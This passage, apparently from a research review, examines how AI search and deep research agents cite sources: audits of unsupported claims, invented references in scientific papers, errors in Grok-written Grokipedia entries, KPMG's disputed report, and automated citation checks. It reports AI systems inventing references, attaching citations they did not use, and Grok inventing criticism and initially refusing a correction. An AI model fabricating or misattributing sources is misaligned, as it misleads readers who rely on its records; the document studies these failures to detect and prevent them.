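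To find unsupported statements, the team had GPT-5 split each answer into statements and discard those irrelevant to the question. A program downloaded the text of the listed sources, and a model judged whether each source supported each statement. A statement counted as unsupported if the model found no listed source that supported it. Such a statement may still be true, or may come from a page that the agent didn't list.

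These are the results for the five deep research modes and GPT-5's ordinary search, as of 27 August 2025:

| System | Statements per answer | Relevant | Relevant but unsupported | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 12.4% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 search | 34.9 | 41.1% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 52.7 | 45.5% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
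| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 13.2% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 22.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The 97.5% for Perplexity is hard to reconcile with the other figures in its row. Each answer had about seven relevant statements, so a 97.5% failure rate means about one supported statement in every six answers. Yet each answer had about six citations, and 58% of them were accurate, or three or four per answer. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that GPT-5 had discarded as irrelevant. The team says such statements were typically introductions and conclusions without factual content.

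Other numbers in the paper also raise doubts. GPT-5's deep research mode scored exactly 87.5% on relevance, source necessity and thoroughness, and its unsupported rate was exactly the remaining 12.5%. The paper also reports roughly 80,000 comparisons between statements and sources. But GPT-5's deep research answers averaged 142 statements and 18 sources each, so comparing every statement with every source would take more than 750,000 comparisons for those answers alone. If the team compared only some of the pairs, some statements would look unsupported because they were never checked against the right source.

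Missing pages have a similar effect. The program couldn't download about 15% of the sources, and the team left these out. If every statement had one supporting page, losing 15% of the pages would make about 15% of statements look unsupported even in a perfect report, which is more than the total unsupported rate for GPT-5's deep research mode. *CompareDR* handles the problem better by giving its judge a separate verdict for insufficient material and instructing it not to treat a failed download as a contradiction.

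The judge was also only moderately reliable. Its verdicts correlated at 0.62 with human labels on a sample of 100. The large gap between GPT-5 and the other deep research modes may well be real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Onweller and colleagues more recently tested 14 models in the same kind of agent. Among the leading models, the cited page supported the claim 77% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, 54% for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% for GPT-5.4 and 39% for GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5.4 had almost no broken links, but the linked pages supported fewer than half of its claims.

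Part of this failure rate may come from how the program matches links to sentences. When a passage ends with a link, the program applies it to all the earlier unlinked sentences in that passage. If a writer cited a page only for the last sentence of a paragraph, the other sentences would fail, even if they were common knowledge. The evaluator also failed any claim it was uncertain about.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls the agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the decline to information overload. With more material, the agent may also write longer passages with fewer links per sentence, which would make the matching rule count more failures. Their tables don't give the number of claims at each limit, so 79% could be as few as 11 out of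 14.

Results also depend on whether auditors count statements or whole answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support. Across the study's seven models, between 50% and 90% of whole answers were not fully supported.

### News stories with a known source

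Auditors can avoid most of these judgments by asking for a source they already know. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism did this in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). They copied an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers. They gave each excerpt to eight search tools and asked for the article's headline, original publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Grok-2, a test version of Grok-3, and Gemini.

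Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. The chatbots still often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer, and the paid versions gave confident wrong answers more often than the free ones. Some links were made up, and others led to syndicated or copied versions of the article. Licensing content to an AI company did not guarantee that a publisher would be cited correctly.

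Citing a copied article misattributes the reporting, and most other audits would miss the error. If an aggregator reposts the newspaper profile of Marlock, the repost supports every claim that the original supports, so it would pass a check of the text. But readers of the record would not learn that the newspaper did the reporting.

Some of the 20 publishers block AI crawlers, so a tool may have been unable to open the article. That would excuse a reply of "not found" but not a wrong answer. The test also used single questions and chatbots from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how often a current agent would misattribute a fact over a long search.

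An audit that asks each question once can't distinguish a system that misreads its sources from one that sometimes doesn't search. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes how ChatGPT denied the capture of Venezuela's president when *Wired* asked about it within hours. When the Tow Center asked the same question two days after the event, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search, although more news coverage was also available by then. Systems also differ in how readily they search. On Amani and colleagues' 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

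### Invented references in scientific papers

The largest audit examined what people publish after using AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, which were preprints and working papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and published biomedical articles from PubMed Central. The team looked up each title in two large databases, used GPT-4o mini to remove non-academic references and clean up the titles, and then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

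Such a search always misses some real references because of misprints or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of references without a match before chatbots became common and treated any later excess as invented, without labeling individual references. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

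This came to about 12,700 references in that month. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. That number is less exact than it looks, because it is partly a projection and because nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined a 10% sample and evidently scaled up the result.

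The audit can't show how many of these references came from search agents, because a published paper doesn't record whether its author used a deep research agent, a chatbot without search, or a program that only polished the text. Fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more invented references, which links the rise to language models in general. The audit also misses any invented references that authors noticed and removed.

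Zhao and colleagues suggest that search tools and research agents may explain why the steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The timing doesn't fit deep research products well, since Google released the first major one in late 2024, but earlier chatbots with search could have contributed.

Training with search may lead models to invent references when they have no search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5 without internet access. They cited far more than their predecessors did and produced more fake references per response. The paper conjectures that these models learned to cite while they had search tools and kept doing so without them. The models are too new to have caused the rise in 2025, but if the conjecture is right, such references can't be fully attributed to either search agents or chatbots without search.

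Invented references are increasing in other counts too, but the measured rates differ widely. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found them in 20 papers from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers in 2025, or 2.59% of that year's papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* in which Topaz and colleagues checked about 97 million biomedical references and found 4,046 fabricated citations. That is roughly 1 in 24,000, compared with 1 in 370 for PubMed Central in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues covered several years and checked references with a standard identifier, which invented references may be less likely to have. Those differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

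Software faults can produce much larger errors. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to nothing. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reports 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The original program read the citations from PDF files, where lost spaces made it join identifiers to the text that followed. None of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated. It also extracted no citations from 16 papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

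Zhao and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this mistake, because a constant rate of software errors would also appear in the earlier years and cancel out. Their estimate could still be wrong if the errors became more common over time, for example because authors began to cite more work that the databases hadn't yet added.

İlter's 13 cases also show that checking whether a source exists can miss false citations. Nine combined details of real publications with invented authors and altered titles or venues. Two of those nine gave the correct arXiv identifier for the paper they distorted, so a program that checked only the identifier would have passed both.

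Invented references can also become harder to detect as people repeat them. Zhao and colleagues compared bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Google Scholar now lists a growing number of works that appear in other papers' references but match no real publication. The team accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so the audit may have missed some of the most widely copied inventions. A search agent that looks up such a title would find an entry and could reasonably conclude that the work exists.

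## Case reports of false records that were published

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, has no human editors. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the entries, publishes them under the label "fact-checked by Grok" and decides which corrections to accept. The site opened with about 885,000 entries and had over six million by August 2026.

xAI hasn't disclosed how Grok writes an entry. Musk has said that programmers told it to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and add, modify and delete material, and many entries contain details from elsewhere on the web. This resembles the work of a search agent. But xAI publishes no trajectories or source ledgers, so outsiders have to guess from the finished entry how an error got in.

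### Two men named Bill Adair

Bill Adair founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University. According to one of Grokipedia's two entries about him, he spent 19 years in minor league baseball and briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) explains that the baseball career belonged to Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, who died in 2002.

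This is entity conflation, the same error that gave Edvin Marlock the hurdler's birthday. Wikipedia has a separate article on each man, and Grokipedia's entries borrow heavily from both, so Grok probably merged the two men itself. A check for contradictions might have caught the mistake, because the entry mixes two lives and the baseball player died five years before PolitiFact was launched.

The other entry is about the right man, but Adair counted 32 errors in it. He classed only seven as hallucinations, meaning details that Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College. A check that caught only made-up details would have missed the other 25 errors. Caulfield, who writes about checking facts with AI, also warns against assuming that every AI error is a hallucination.

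Grokipedia's entry on Adair is 5,600 words long and explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. Wikipedia's article on him has 700 words and, by his account, no errors. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because at the Grokipedia entry's rate of one error per 175 words, a 700-word article would have four.

Adair still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia. He finds that it adds content and context Wikipedia often lacks, and that AI is good at finding details on obscure websites. Wikipedia's article about him dwells on trivial events, underplays larger ones and includes no criticism of his work.

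### Articles that nobody wrote

Charlie Savage, a *New York Times* reporter, writes in *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* that Grok got the basic facts about him right and gave more detail than Wikipedia, down to the level of honors on his degree. The falsehoods were mostly in passages about politics, such as a section headed "Controversies and Criticism".

One passage was about Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer who pleaded guilty in August 2020 to making a false statement. According to the entry, Savage wrote about the case on July 30 and Andrew McCarthy of *National Review* attacked his coverage a few days later, but neither article exists. Savage actually criticized McCarthy's articles about the case in late August, and McCarthy conceded the main point.

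The entry's footnote links to that concession. The page exists and discusses the right people and case, so it would pass a dead-link test and probably a relevance test. Only checking who had criticized whom would show that the source contradicts the claim.

Grok reversed another dispute in the same way. Savage and a lawyer hired by the *Times* had demanded corrections from the *Washington Examiner*, which made one of them. Grok wrote in the entry that the *Examiner* demanded that Savage retract his reporting in 2022.

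Other passages exaggerated real criticism. The law professor Charlie Dunlap had complained that Savage's book on the Obama administration paid little attention to military lawyers. The entry cited this as evidence of bias in the administration's favor. Dunlap called the book a polemic, but he didn't accuse Savage of that bias and wrote that he didn't think the omission showed hostility to the military.

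Savage believes that xAI's instructions require Grok to include conservative criticism, so it invents some when it can't find enough. One related experiment gives this explanation limited support. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three other models write encyclopedia articles from memory in a neutral, left-leaning or conservative voice. The voice changed the vocabulary and emphasis, but accuracy on claims that the evidence could settle differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between voices. These articles covered subjects such as the US civil rights movement, which have plenty of real criticism to report, so the result doesn't rule out Savage's explanation.

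The heading "Controversies and Criticism" may be enough to cause the problem, like the "Education" field in Marlock's record. Comparing the same person's entry with and without the heading would test this.

### Who checks an entry, and who writes about it

Adair and Savage both looked up their own entries, found serious errors and had somewhere to publish what they found. People who find nothing wrong have less reason to write. Even if only one entry in a thousand were badly wrong, Grokipedia would have about 6,000 bad entries. These accounts therefore show that certain errors happen, but not how often.

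Case reports are more useful for identifying kinds of error, because the subjects of entries know things that other reviewers can't look up. For example, no web page is likely to state that Adair didn't win an award from Manhattan College. But subjects also care how they appear, and may count fair criticism as an error. Savage's account is easier to trust here because he gives dates and published replies that readers can check, whereas the count of 32 depends on Adair's judgment.

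Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger found that Grok had made plausible but wrong connections. In his piece *Grokipedia*, he complains that the entry about him implied his father's work as a seabird biologist had helped make Sanger an agnostic. He also found a false claim about his views that journalists had published earlier. Grok may have copied that claim accurately from a bad source, which would make it the same kind of error as repeating a planted page.

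PolitiFact examined Grokipedia in November 2025 and found a misattribution in the entry on the singer Feist. Grok had copied Wikipedia's article and added that her father died in May 2021, citing a 2017 *Vice* ranking of Canadian indie rock songs. The date may be right, but a 2017 article can't be the source for it. A program that compared the two dates could have rejected the citation without reading the page.

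*Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025) is a more favorable review, a blog post by an enthusiast whose own work the entry often cites. The enthusiast found no outright hallucinations and thought the entry might help a general reader, but called it "dangerously almost accurate". Such an entry may be harder to correct than one about a baseball career that never happened, because only a specialist would notice the mistakes.

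### Comparisons across many entries

Saeed and Razniewski avoided self-selection by taking the 1,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles that also had a Grokipedia entry. They compared the Grokipedia entries with articles on the same subjects that GPT-5 mini wrote without searching. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article and checked whether Wikipedia supported, contradicted or didn't settle each one. Saeed and Razniewski repeated the check with pages from 133 other websites that they considered reliable.

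| Share of claims | Grokipedia, against Wikipedia | GPT-5 mini, against Wikipedia | Grokipedia, against other sites | GPT-5 mini, against other sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 79.1% | 86.0% | 73.4% | 76.3% |
| Contradicted | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Not settled | 19.1% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 23.0% |

Grokipedia's false rate was more than double GPT-5 mini's in both checks. Different models wrote the two sets, so the gap doesn't show that searching made the entries worse. Grokipedia's entries were also longer, averaging 7,376 words compared with 2,016 for GPT-5 mini's, and longer entries tend to include details that are easier to get wrong.

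The judge was least reliable on "contradicted" verdicts, which matter most here. Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind. The reviewer found only 24 contradicted claims in the whole sample, so at least nine of the judge's 33 "contradicted" verdicts were wrong. Similar mistakes would affect both encyclopedias, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the individual rates.

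A false rate of 1.8% is much lower than Adair's 32 errors suggest. If his entry makes one claim every 15 to 20 words, it contains roughly 280 to 370 claims, and about 9% to 11% of them are wrong. His entry may be unusually bad, but the audit would also have missed many of the errors he found. Wikipedia doesn't list awards that people didn't win, so the judge would have marked the Manhattan College award "not settled", as it did 19.1% of Grokipedia's claims. The most-edited articles also cover famous subjects, for which there is more good material to copy.

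Ten claims are also a small sample of a 7,000-word entry, and the judge may have picked mostly from the introduction. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that entries resemble Wikipedia most in the introduction and steadily less after that.

Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 entries, nearly all of Grokipedia, within three days of its launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. The researchers then compared the sources cited by the two encyclopedias, using Wikipedia editors' ratings of 880 websites.

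| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The share of articles citing a blacklisted site is nine times as high on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources, but that alone would only roughly double the share. Among entries without the Wikipedia notice, the share is 11.7%, compared with 0.9% for the matching Wikipedia articles. Grok therefore seems to cite worse sources when it relies less on Wikipedia's text.

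The list reflects the judgment of Wikipedia's own editors, whom Musk accuses of bias. But Triedman and Mantzarlis found a similar pattern with reliability scores that combine several outside ratings. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a Wikimedia company, although the study was independent of it. More importantly, they didn't check any claims. A disreputable site can be right about a date of birth, and Savage's entry cited respectable sources for false statements.

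Grok may also rely heavily on what people publish about themselves. The internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman reports in Prospect that 23 of the 98 citations in his entry lead to his personal website, compared with three of the 29 in his Wikipedia entry. Personal websites can supply the accurate details that Savage noticed, but they're unlikely to mention a suspension or a failed project.

### Persuading Grok to delete a falsehood

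*Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes how a reader using the name Virginia Belmont sent Grok a link to Savage's blog post and asked it to make the necessary corrections. Grok refused, replying that the request was too vague and that the only evidence was a self-published page by the person the entry was about.

That would be a sensible policy for most edits, such as correcting a date, where someone can point to a source with the right one. But it makes an invented event very hard to remove, because sources rarely state that a particular article was never written.

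Savage found a way around this. According to the entry, McCarthy accused him in early August of quoting selectively from Clinesmith's plea agreement, but the agreement didn't exist until August 19. Belmont asked Grok to remove only that claim, and linked to a Justice Department press release about the plea as well as Savage's post. Grok agreed, and this time described the post as reliable because it came from the subject of the article. Savage later persuaded Grok to fix or delete most of the other false claims.

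Grok had added the story without a supporting source but required independent evidence to remove it. A guarded pipeline would remove any claim that no page in its source ledger supports, without requiring proof from the person the claim concerns.

### Five months without corrections

Savage's timing was lucky, because Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits around April 24, 2026, as DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*. They noticed suggestions that had been pending for more than six weeks and first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics. To test this, they suggested a simple edit saying that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, but it also went unanswered.

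DiResta and Robertson then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits. They found no decisions from the previous three months, and 13,002 suggestions were still waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 to see whether Grok was updating entries outside the public queue, and found no changes to the main text of any page.

Before the freeze, the system had approved 76.5% of factual corrections, and in the first months it usually decided within minutes. But it may already have been falling behind. After April, readers sent in about 216 suggestions a week, or roughly 3,000 by early August. If both counts are right, around 10,000 of the suggestions still waiting date from before the freeze.

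The public edit log was also unreliable. After Grok apparently rewrote much of the site on March 14, many edits it had accepted were listed as rejected, even when their content was still in the entry. On the page for the actress Prunella Scales, this happened to nine of ten early edits. The current log could therefore understate how often Grok accepts corrections.

*Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), from Columbia Journalism Review's Tow Center, found that Grok had become the main source of suggested edits as well as their reviewer. In DiResta and Robertson's sample, Grok's accounts made 57.8% of all requests. When the same model writes a claim, suggests edits and approves them, an error can survive every stage.

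Adair reports that updates resumed in late September, about five months after they stopped. His account of the 32 errors and the baseball career appeared in November. During the freeze, entries that were right in April could become wrong in the same way as the Eastmere staff page. The errors could also spread, because other AI systems cite Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson quote a March 2026 count of about 356,000 such citations, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia.

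### KPMG's report on AI

Firms that promise human review have published false records too. In October 2025 the consultancy KPMG released a report on how businesses use AI agents. It described AI projects at the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. GPTZero, which sells software that detects AI-written text, challenged those accounts. The *Financial Times* then checked them, and all four organizations disputed them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*.

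GPTZero judged only five of the report's 45 citations accurate, according to *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), another AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor. GPTZero benefits commercially from such findings, so the organizations' own denials are stronger evidence than its count. KPMG's figures also conflicted. The report put the share of chief executives who ranked AI as their top investment at 55%, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, while a KPMG survey published the same month put it at 71%.

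KPMG removed the report in June 2026 and began an investigation. A spokesperson said the firm expects its staff to have people validate content and verify sources, as quoted in The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*. The statement doesn't explain how the report was written. GPTZero's Paul Esau suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations.

No public evidence shows that a search agent wrote the report. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026) says only that KPMG "apparently" used AI to source parts of it. The Decoder suggests that careless use of AI search may have caused the errors, because many of the citations were loose paraphrases. A chatbot without search could have produced similar errors, and so could an employee who asked a model to tidy a list of references. The case is therefore good evidence that false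 claims can get past a firm's review policy, but weak evidence about search agents.

The report was online for about eight months. City AM reports that trade publications and a Czech newspaper had already repeated some of its claims, and that ChatGPT and Gemini were citing it. Removing the original doesn't remove those copies. A search agent that finds one will see a claim credited to a well-known firm, and the claim will probably pass a check of the source's reputation.

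## Tests of automatic checks on what agents write

KPMG expects its staff to verify sources by hand. An agent that compiles a biography for $0.15 can write records much faster than people can check them, so developers try to automate the checking. A program can test whether a cited link works, whether the agent retrieved the page, whether a passage on the page supports the claim, and whether a separate search gives the same answer. Each test generally takes more work than the one before it. The table shows all four tests applied to the faults in Edvin Marlock's record.

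| Fault | Link works | Page is in the ledger | Passage supports the claim | Independent search agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hurdler's birthday | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught, if the search establishes which Marlock it has found |
| Law degree, no source | No citation to test | No citation to test | Caught | Probably caught |
| Starting date credited to the minutes | Passes | Passes | Caught | Passes, because the date is right |
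| Ada Quill as superior, no source | No citation to test | No citation to test | Caught | Caught, if her successor is named online |
| Outdated end of term | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught, if the council's decision is online |

The first two checks catch none of these faults. Their purpose is to catch invented sources, which Marlock's record doesn't contain.

### Does the link work?

Rao and colleagues turned the method from their audit into urlhealth, a free 83-line tool. It classes each link as live, dead but archived, probably invented, or unknown. The unknown group includes links to sites that block automated visitors.

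The team gave urlhealth to three models as they answered 435 questions written by experts. The models could test their own links and correct them over several rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged four rounds, GPT-5.1 two and a half, and Gemini 2.5 Pro one and a half.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | With the tool, headline result | With the tool, dead or probably invented in the detailed results | Unknown |
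|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The headline and detailed results don't match. The detailed results may include links that a model proposed and later dropped, which would explain the higher figures for GPT-5.1 and Gemini but not the lower one for Claude. Broken links became about 7 to 10 times rarer in the detailed results and 6 to 79 times rarer in the headline results. Both are large improvements for such a simple tool.

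Some of the improvement may come from citing fewer links. GPT-5.1 averaged 46.4 links per question in the team's larger test, which counted every address in the search tools' output. With urlhealth, it averaged 11.1. If the "before" rates come from that output, they include pages that the model would never have cited. Some of the unknown links are also dead. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of them from the larger test in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. At that rate, unknown links would add another 1 to 2 percentage points of dead links to each model's total.

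A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse in a preliminary test. About 7.5% of its final links didn't work, and 48 invented addresses survived as many as 14 rounds of correction. The model ran the tool, received the warning and proposed the same addresses again. Rao and colleagues attributed this to the model's poor use of tools.

Work by Gumaan, summarized in *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2026), suggests a more specific cause. Small models were more likely to repeat a failed call after seeing a record of its failure, with the probability rising from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from having the text of the failed call in the model's context, and replacing that text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the repetition. Gumaan's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so GPT-5 nano may behave differently.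 But a pipeline can easily delete a flagged address from the model's context and block the address if it reappears.

A working link is weak evidence for the claim beside it. When a page doesn't exist, some sites return their home page, or an error message that a program reads as a normal page. Rao and colleagues measured only whether the final links worked, so they would have counted it as a success if a model replaced a dead link with an irrelevant live one.

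Onweller and colleagues add a relevance test, in which a model reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether the page is on the same topic as the claim. This would catch a link to an unrelated page, but probably not a footnote like the one in Charlie Savage's Grokipedia entry, where a relevant page contradicted the claim.

### References without a link

Many scholarly references have no link, so a program has to search for the work. The program in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) starts with the steps that use the fewest resources. It checks its saved results first, then any link in the reference, then scholarly databases, and finally the open web.

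A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a cited work is invented, because one wrong detail in the reference can keep the real source out of the results (*CiteAnchor*, 2026). The paper's program therefore revises the query when it finds no plausible match or when every candidate is a different work.

The human annotators for *CiteAudit* (2026) labelled a reference as hallucinated if they found no matching work or if important details clashed with the official record. A reference to a real paper with the wrong authors can therefore get the same label as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, although someone who maintains a database would need to correct the first and delete the second.

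Rao and colleagues report that the *CiteAudit* checker was 97% accurate on references generated for the test and 90% accurate on real cases. Even 90% can be too low when invented references are rare. In August 2025, about 1 in 370 references in PubMed Central was invented. At that rate, a checker that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine references would raise about 37 false alarms for each invented reference.

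### Did the agent retrieve the page?

To check a citation against the source ledger, a program looks for the cited address or identifier in the log of what the agent retrieved, and rejects the citation if it isn't there. This requires no judgment and no further visit to the web. It also catches real addresses that the model remembered or guessed but never retrieved, which a link check misses.

*From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a literature review in which an AI agent for the Earth sciences cited 21 papers by DOI, the standard identifier for a publication. Seven of the DOIs had not appeared in any search result the agent received. Some contained typical formatting errors that the team traced to the model's training. The team's software now compares every DOI with the sources the agent retrieved.

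The case comes from a catalogue of 28 incidents in four systems that Kuznetsov and colleagues built. They chose the incidents to illustrate kinds of failure and warn readers not to calculate rates from them. A third of the citations in one review had no source in the log, but we can't infer from this how often the problem occurs.

A developer can also make invented links impossible by letting the agent cite only from the ledger. OpenAI's WebGPT worked this way in 2022, collecting its references from pages it had visited. Rao and colleagues recommend a similar restriction for current systems.

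An agent may cite a page in the ledger that had no influence on its claim. Rao and colleagues report that *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* found that models had attached up to 57% of citations after answering from memory. Those citations led to retrieved documents, so they would all pass a check against the ledger.

The ledger can also be wrong. One of Kuznetsov and colleagues' programs saved downloaded climate data under a label that left out the months requested. When an agent later asked for the whole year, the program supplied a saved file that covered only June to August, and the incomplete data became the baseline for comparing several models. In another incident, a software update broke a literature search, and the log recorded the crash as "no relevant documents found". A ledger needs to record both what the agent asked for and what it received, and to distinguish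 searches that failed from searches that found nothing.

Systems with several agents also need a shared numbering for sources. In the system that Hirsch and colleagues studied, each researcher agent numbered its own sources, so the same number could refer to different pages in different notes. Their annotators had instructions not to confuse these sources. A model that assembles the final report could easily do so, and checking that the cited page is in the ledger would not catch the error, because both pages would be there.

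### The price of a strict rule

A strict citation rule can also block good work. Bozoğlan and colleagues studied LibreDB Studio, an open-source program they help develop, whose agent answers questions about a database. The agent doesn't search the web, but its citation rule would suit a guarded pipeline. Every claim in a report must cite something the agent obtained during the same run, such as a query result, and the server refuses the report if it can't find a cited item in the log.

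The team ran the agent 8,199 times, mostly with small models on a local computer. The server refused reports 9,707 times, 3,464 times because a citation didn't match the log and 6,243 times because the report had the wrong form. Refusals are counted per attempt, and a model could fail several times in one run.

Some of the refused work was correct apart from its format. One model proposed a sensible change to a database with a reason and a genuine citation, but put three of the values under the wrong field names. The server replied that three fields were missing, and the model sent the same arrangement four times. Other refused calls had the right identifier under a slightly wrong label. In 27 of 69 final messages the team examined, the model had written a complete call as ordinary text, which the server didn't check for calls.

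The server didn't log the contents of refused calls, and the team captured them for only a few runs, so nobody can tell how many of the 3,464 unmatched citations were invented and how many were garbled versions of real identifiers. The study shows that the rule has a downside, but can't show how that compares with the benefit of the false claims it stopped.

The team then made five changes to the server, such as accepting a misnamed field when its meaning was clear, but kept the citation rule. Six models succeeded in 6 to 21 more runs out of about 30, and one of them went from 0 to 21. Some of this improvement may be chance, because the team retested models that had scored badly, and some earlier scores combined runs under different settings. Still, the results support a rule that is strict about whether a source is in the ledger but lenient about how the model formats the citation.

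### Does the passage support the claim?

A support check applies the audits' claim-by-claim method before a claim enters the record. It catches misattributions, and it also catches fabrications if it treats uncited claims as failures.

The accuracy of automatic checks depends heavily on the method. Rao and colleagues cite results for several checking programs. SemanticCite correctly classified how well a source supported a claim 84% of the time, which would mean one or two wrong verdicts in a ten-field record. CiteGuard scored 68% on a test of matching claims to sources, where people scored 70%. CiteEval's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings of citation quality, compared with 0.22 for an older method that tested only whether one text implied the other.

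Even a perfect support check would pass the hurdler's birthday, the outdated end of Marlock's term and anything copied faithfully from a planted page.

### Does an independent search agree?

To catch those errors, a verifier has to run its own search on the claim, look for evidence the writer didn't use, and compare what it finds with the record.

A verifier that searches for "Edvin Marlock born 9 May 1988" will find the hurdler and confirm the mistake. The agent in the crossword case made a similar error when it put its wrong candidate into every query. It is better to search for the birth date of the deputy harbour master of Eastmere and leave out the proposed answer.

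Zhu and colleagues scored their political biographies with GPT-5 mini, which rated the support for each claim from 1 to 5 and passed claims rated 4 or 5. They tested this verifier on a sample of 18 officials. Human reviewers agreed with it 88.2% of the time. A separate search service, Exa, looked for its own evidence, and its results matched the verifier's on 90.2% of claims. In another test, on 500 claims about Chinese officials, two research assistants agreed with the verifier 91% of the time.

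Those numbers look better than they are if most claims are easy to pass. Suppose 90% of the claims have support, and two judges each pass a random 90%. They will agree 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If 82% agreement were expected by chance, 88.2% agreement would give a kappa of 0.34, and 90.2% would give 0.46. The actual kappas depend on how many of the audited claims had support.

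An independent search also fails when the false claim has spread, as the claim about bixonimania did. It can fail on obscure subjects too, because the only page about an Eastmere official may be the one the agent already used.

### A pipeline for political biographies

Zhu and colleagues' own pipeline relies mainly on separating the searcher from the coder, which fills in the record. A supervisor model keeps a summary of the findings so far and a list of gaps, and gives the searcher one gap at a time. Each gap has a counter of failed attempts, so the supervisor can end the search and leave the gap unresolved. Separating the jobs let the team test coding and searching in different experiments.

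Trained research assistants had already coded the careers of the 197 Chinese officials in the coding test, mainly from the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. Four models coded the same officials' Baidu pages. The team compared precision, the share of a record's claims that are correct, and recall, the share of the known correct claims that the record includes.

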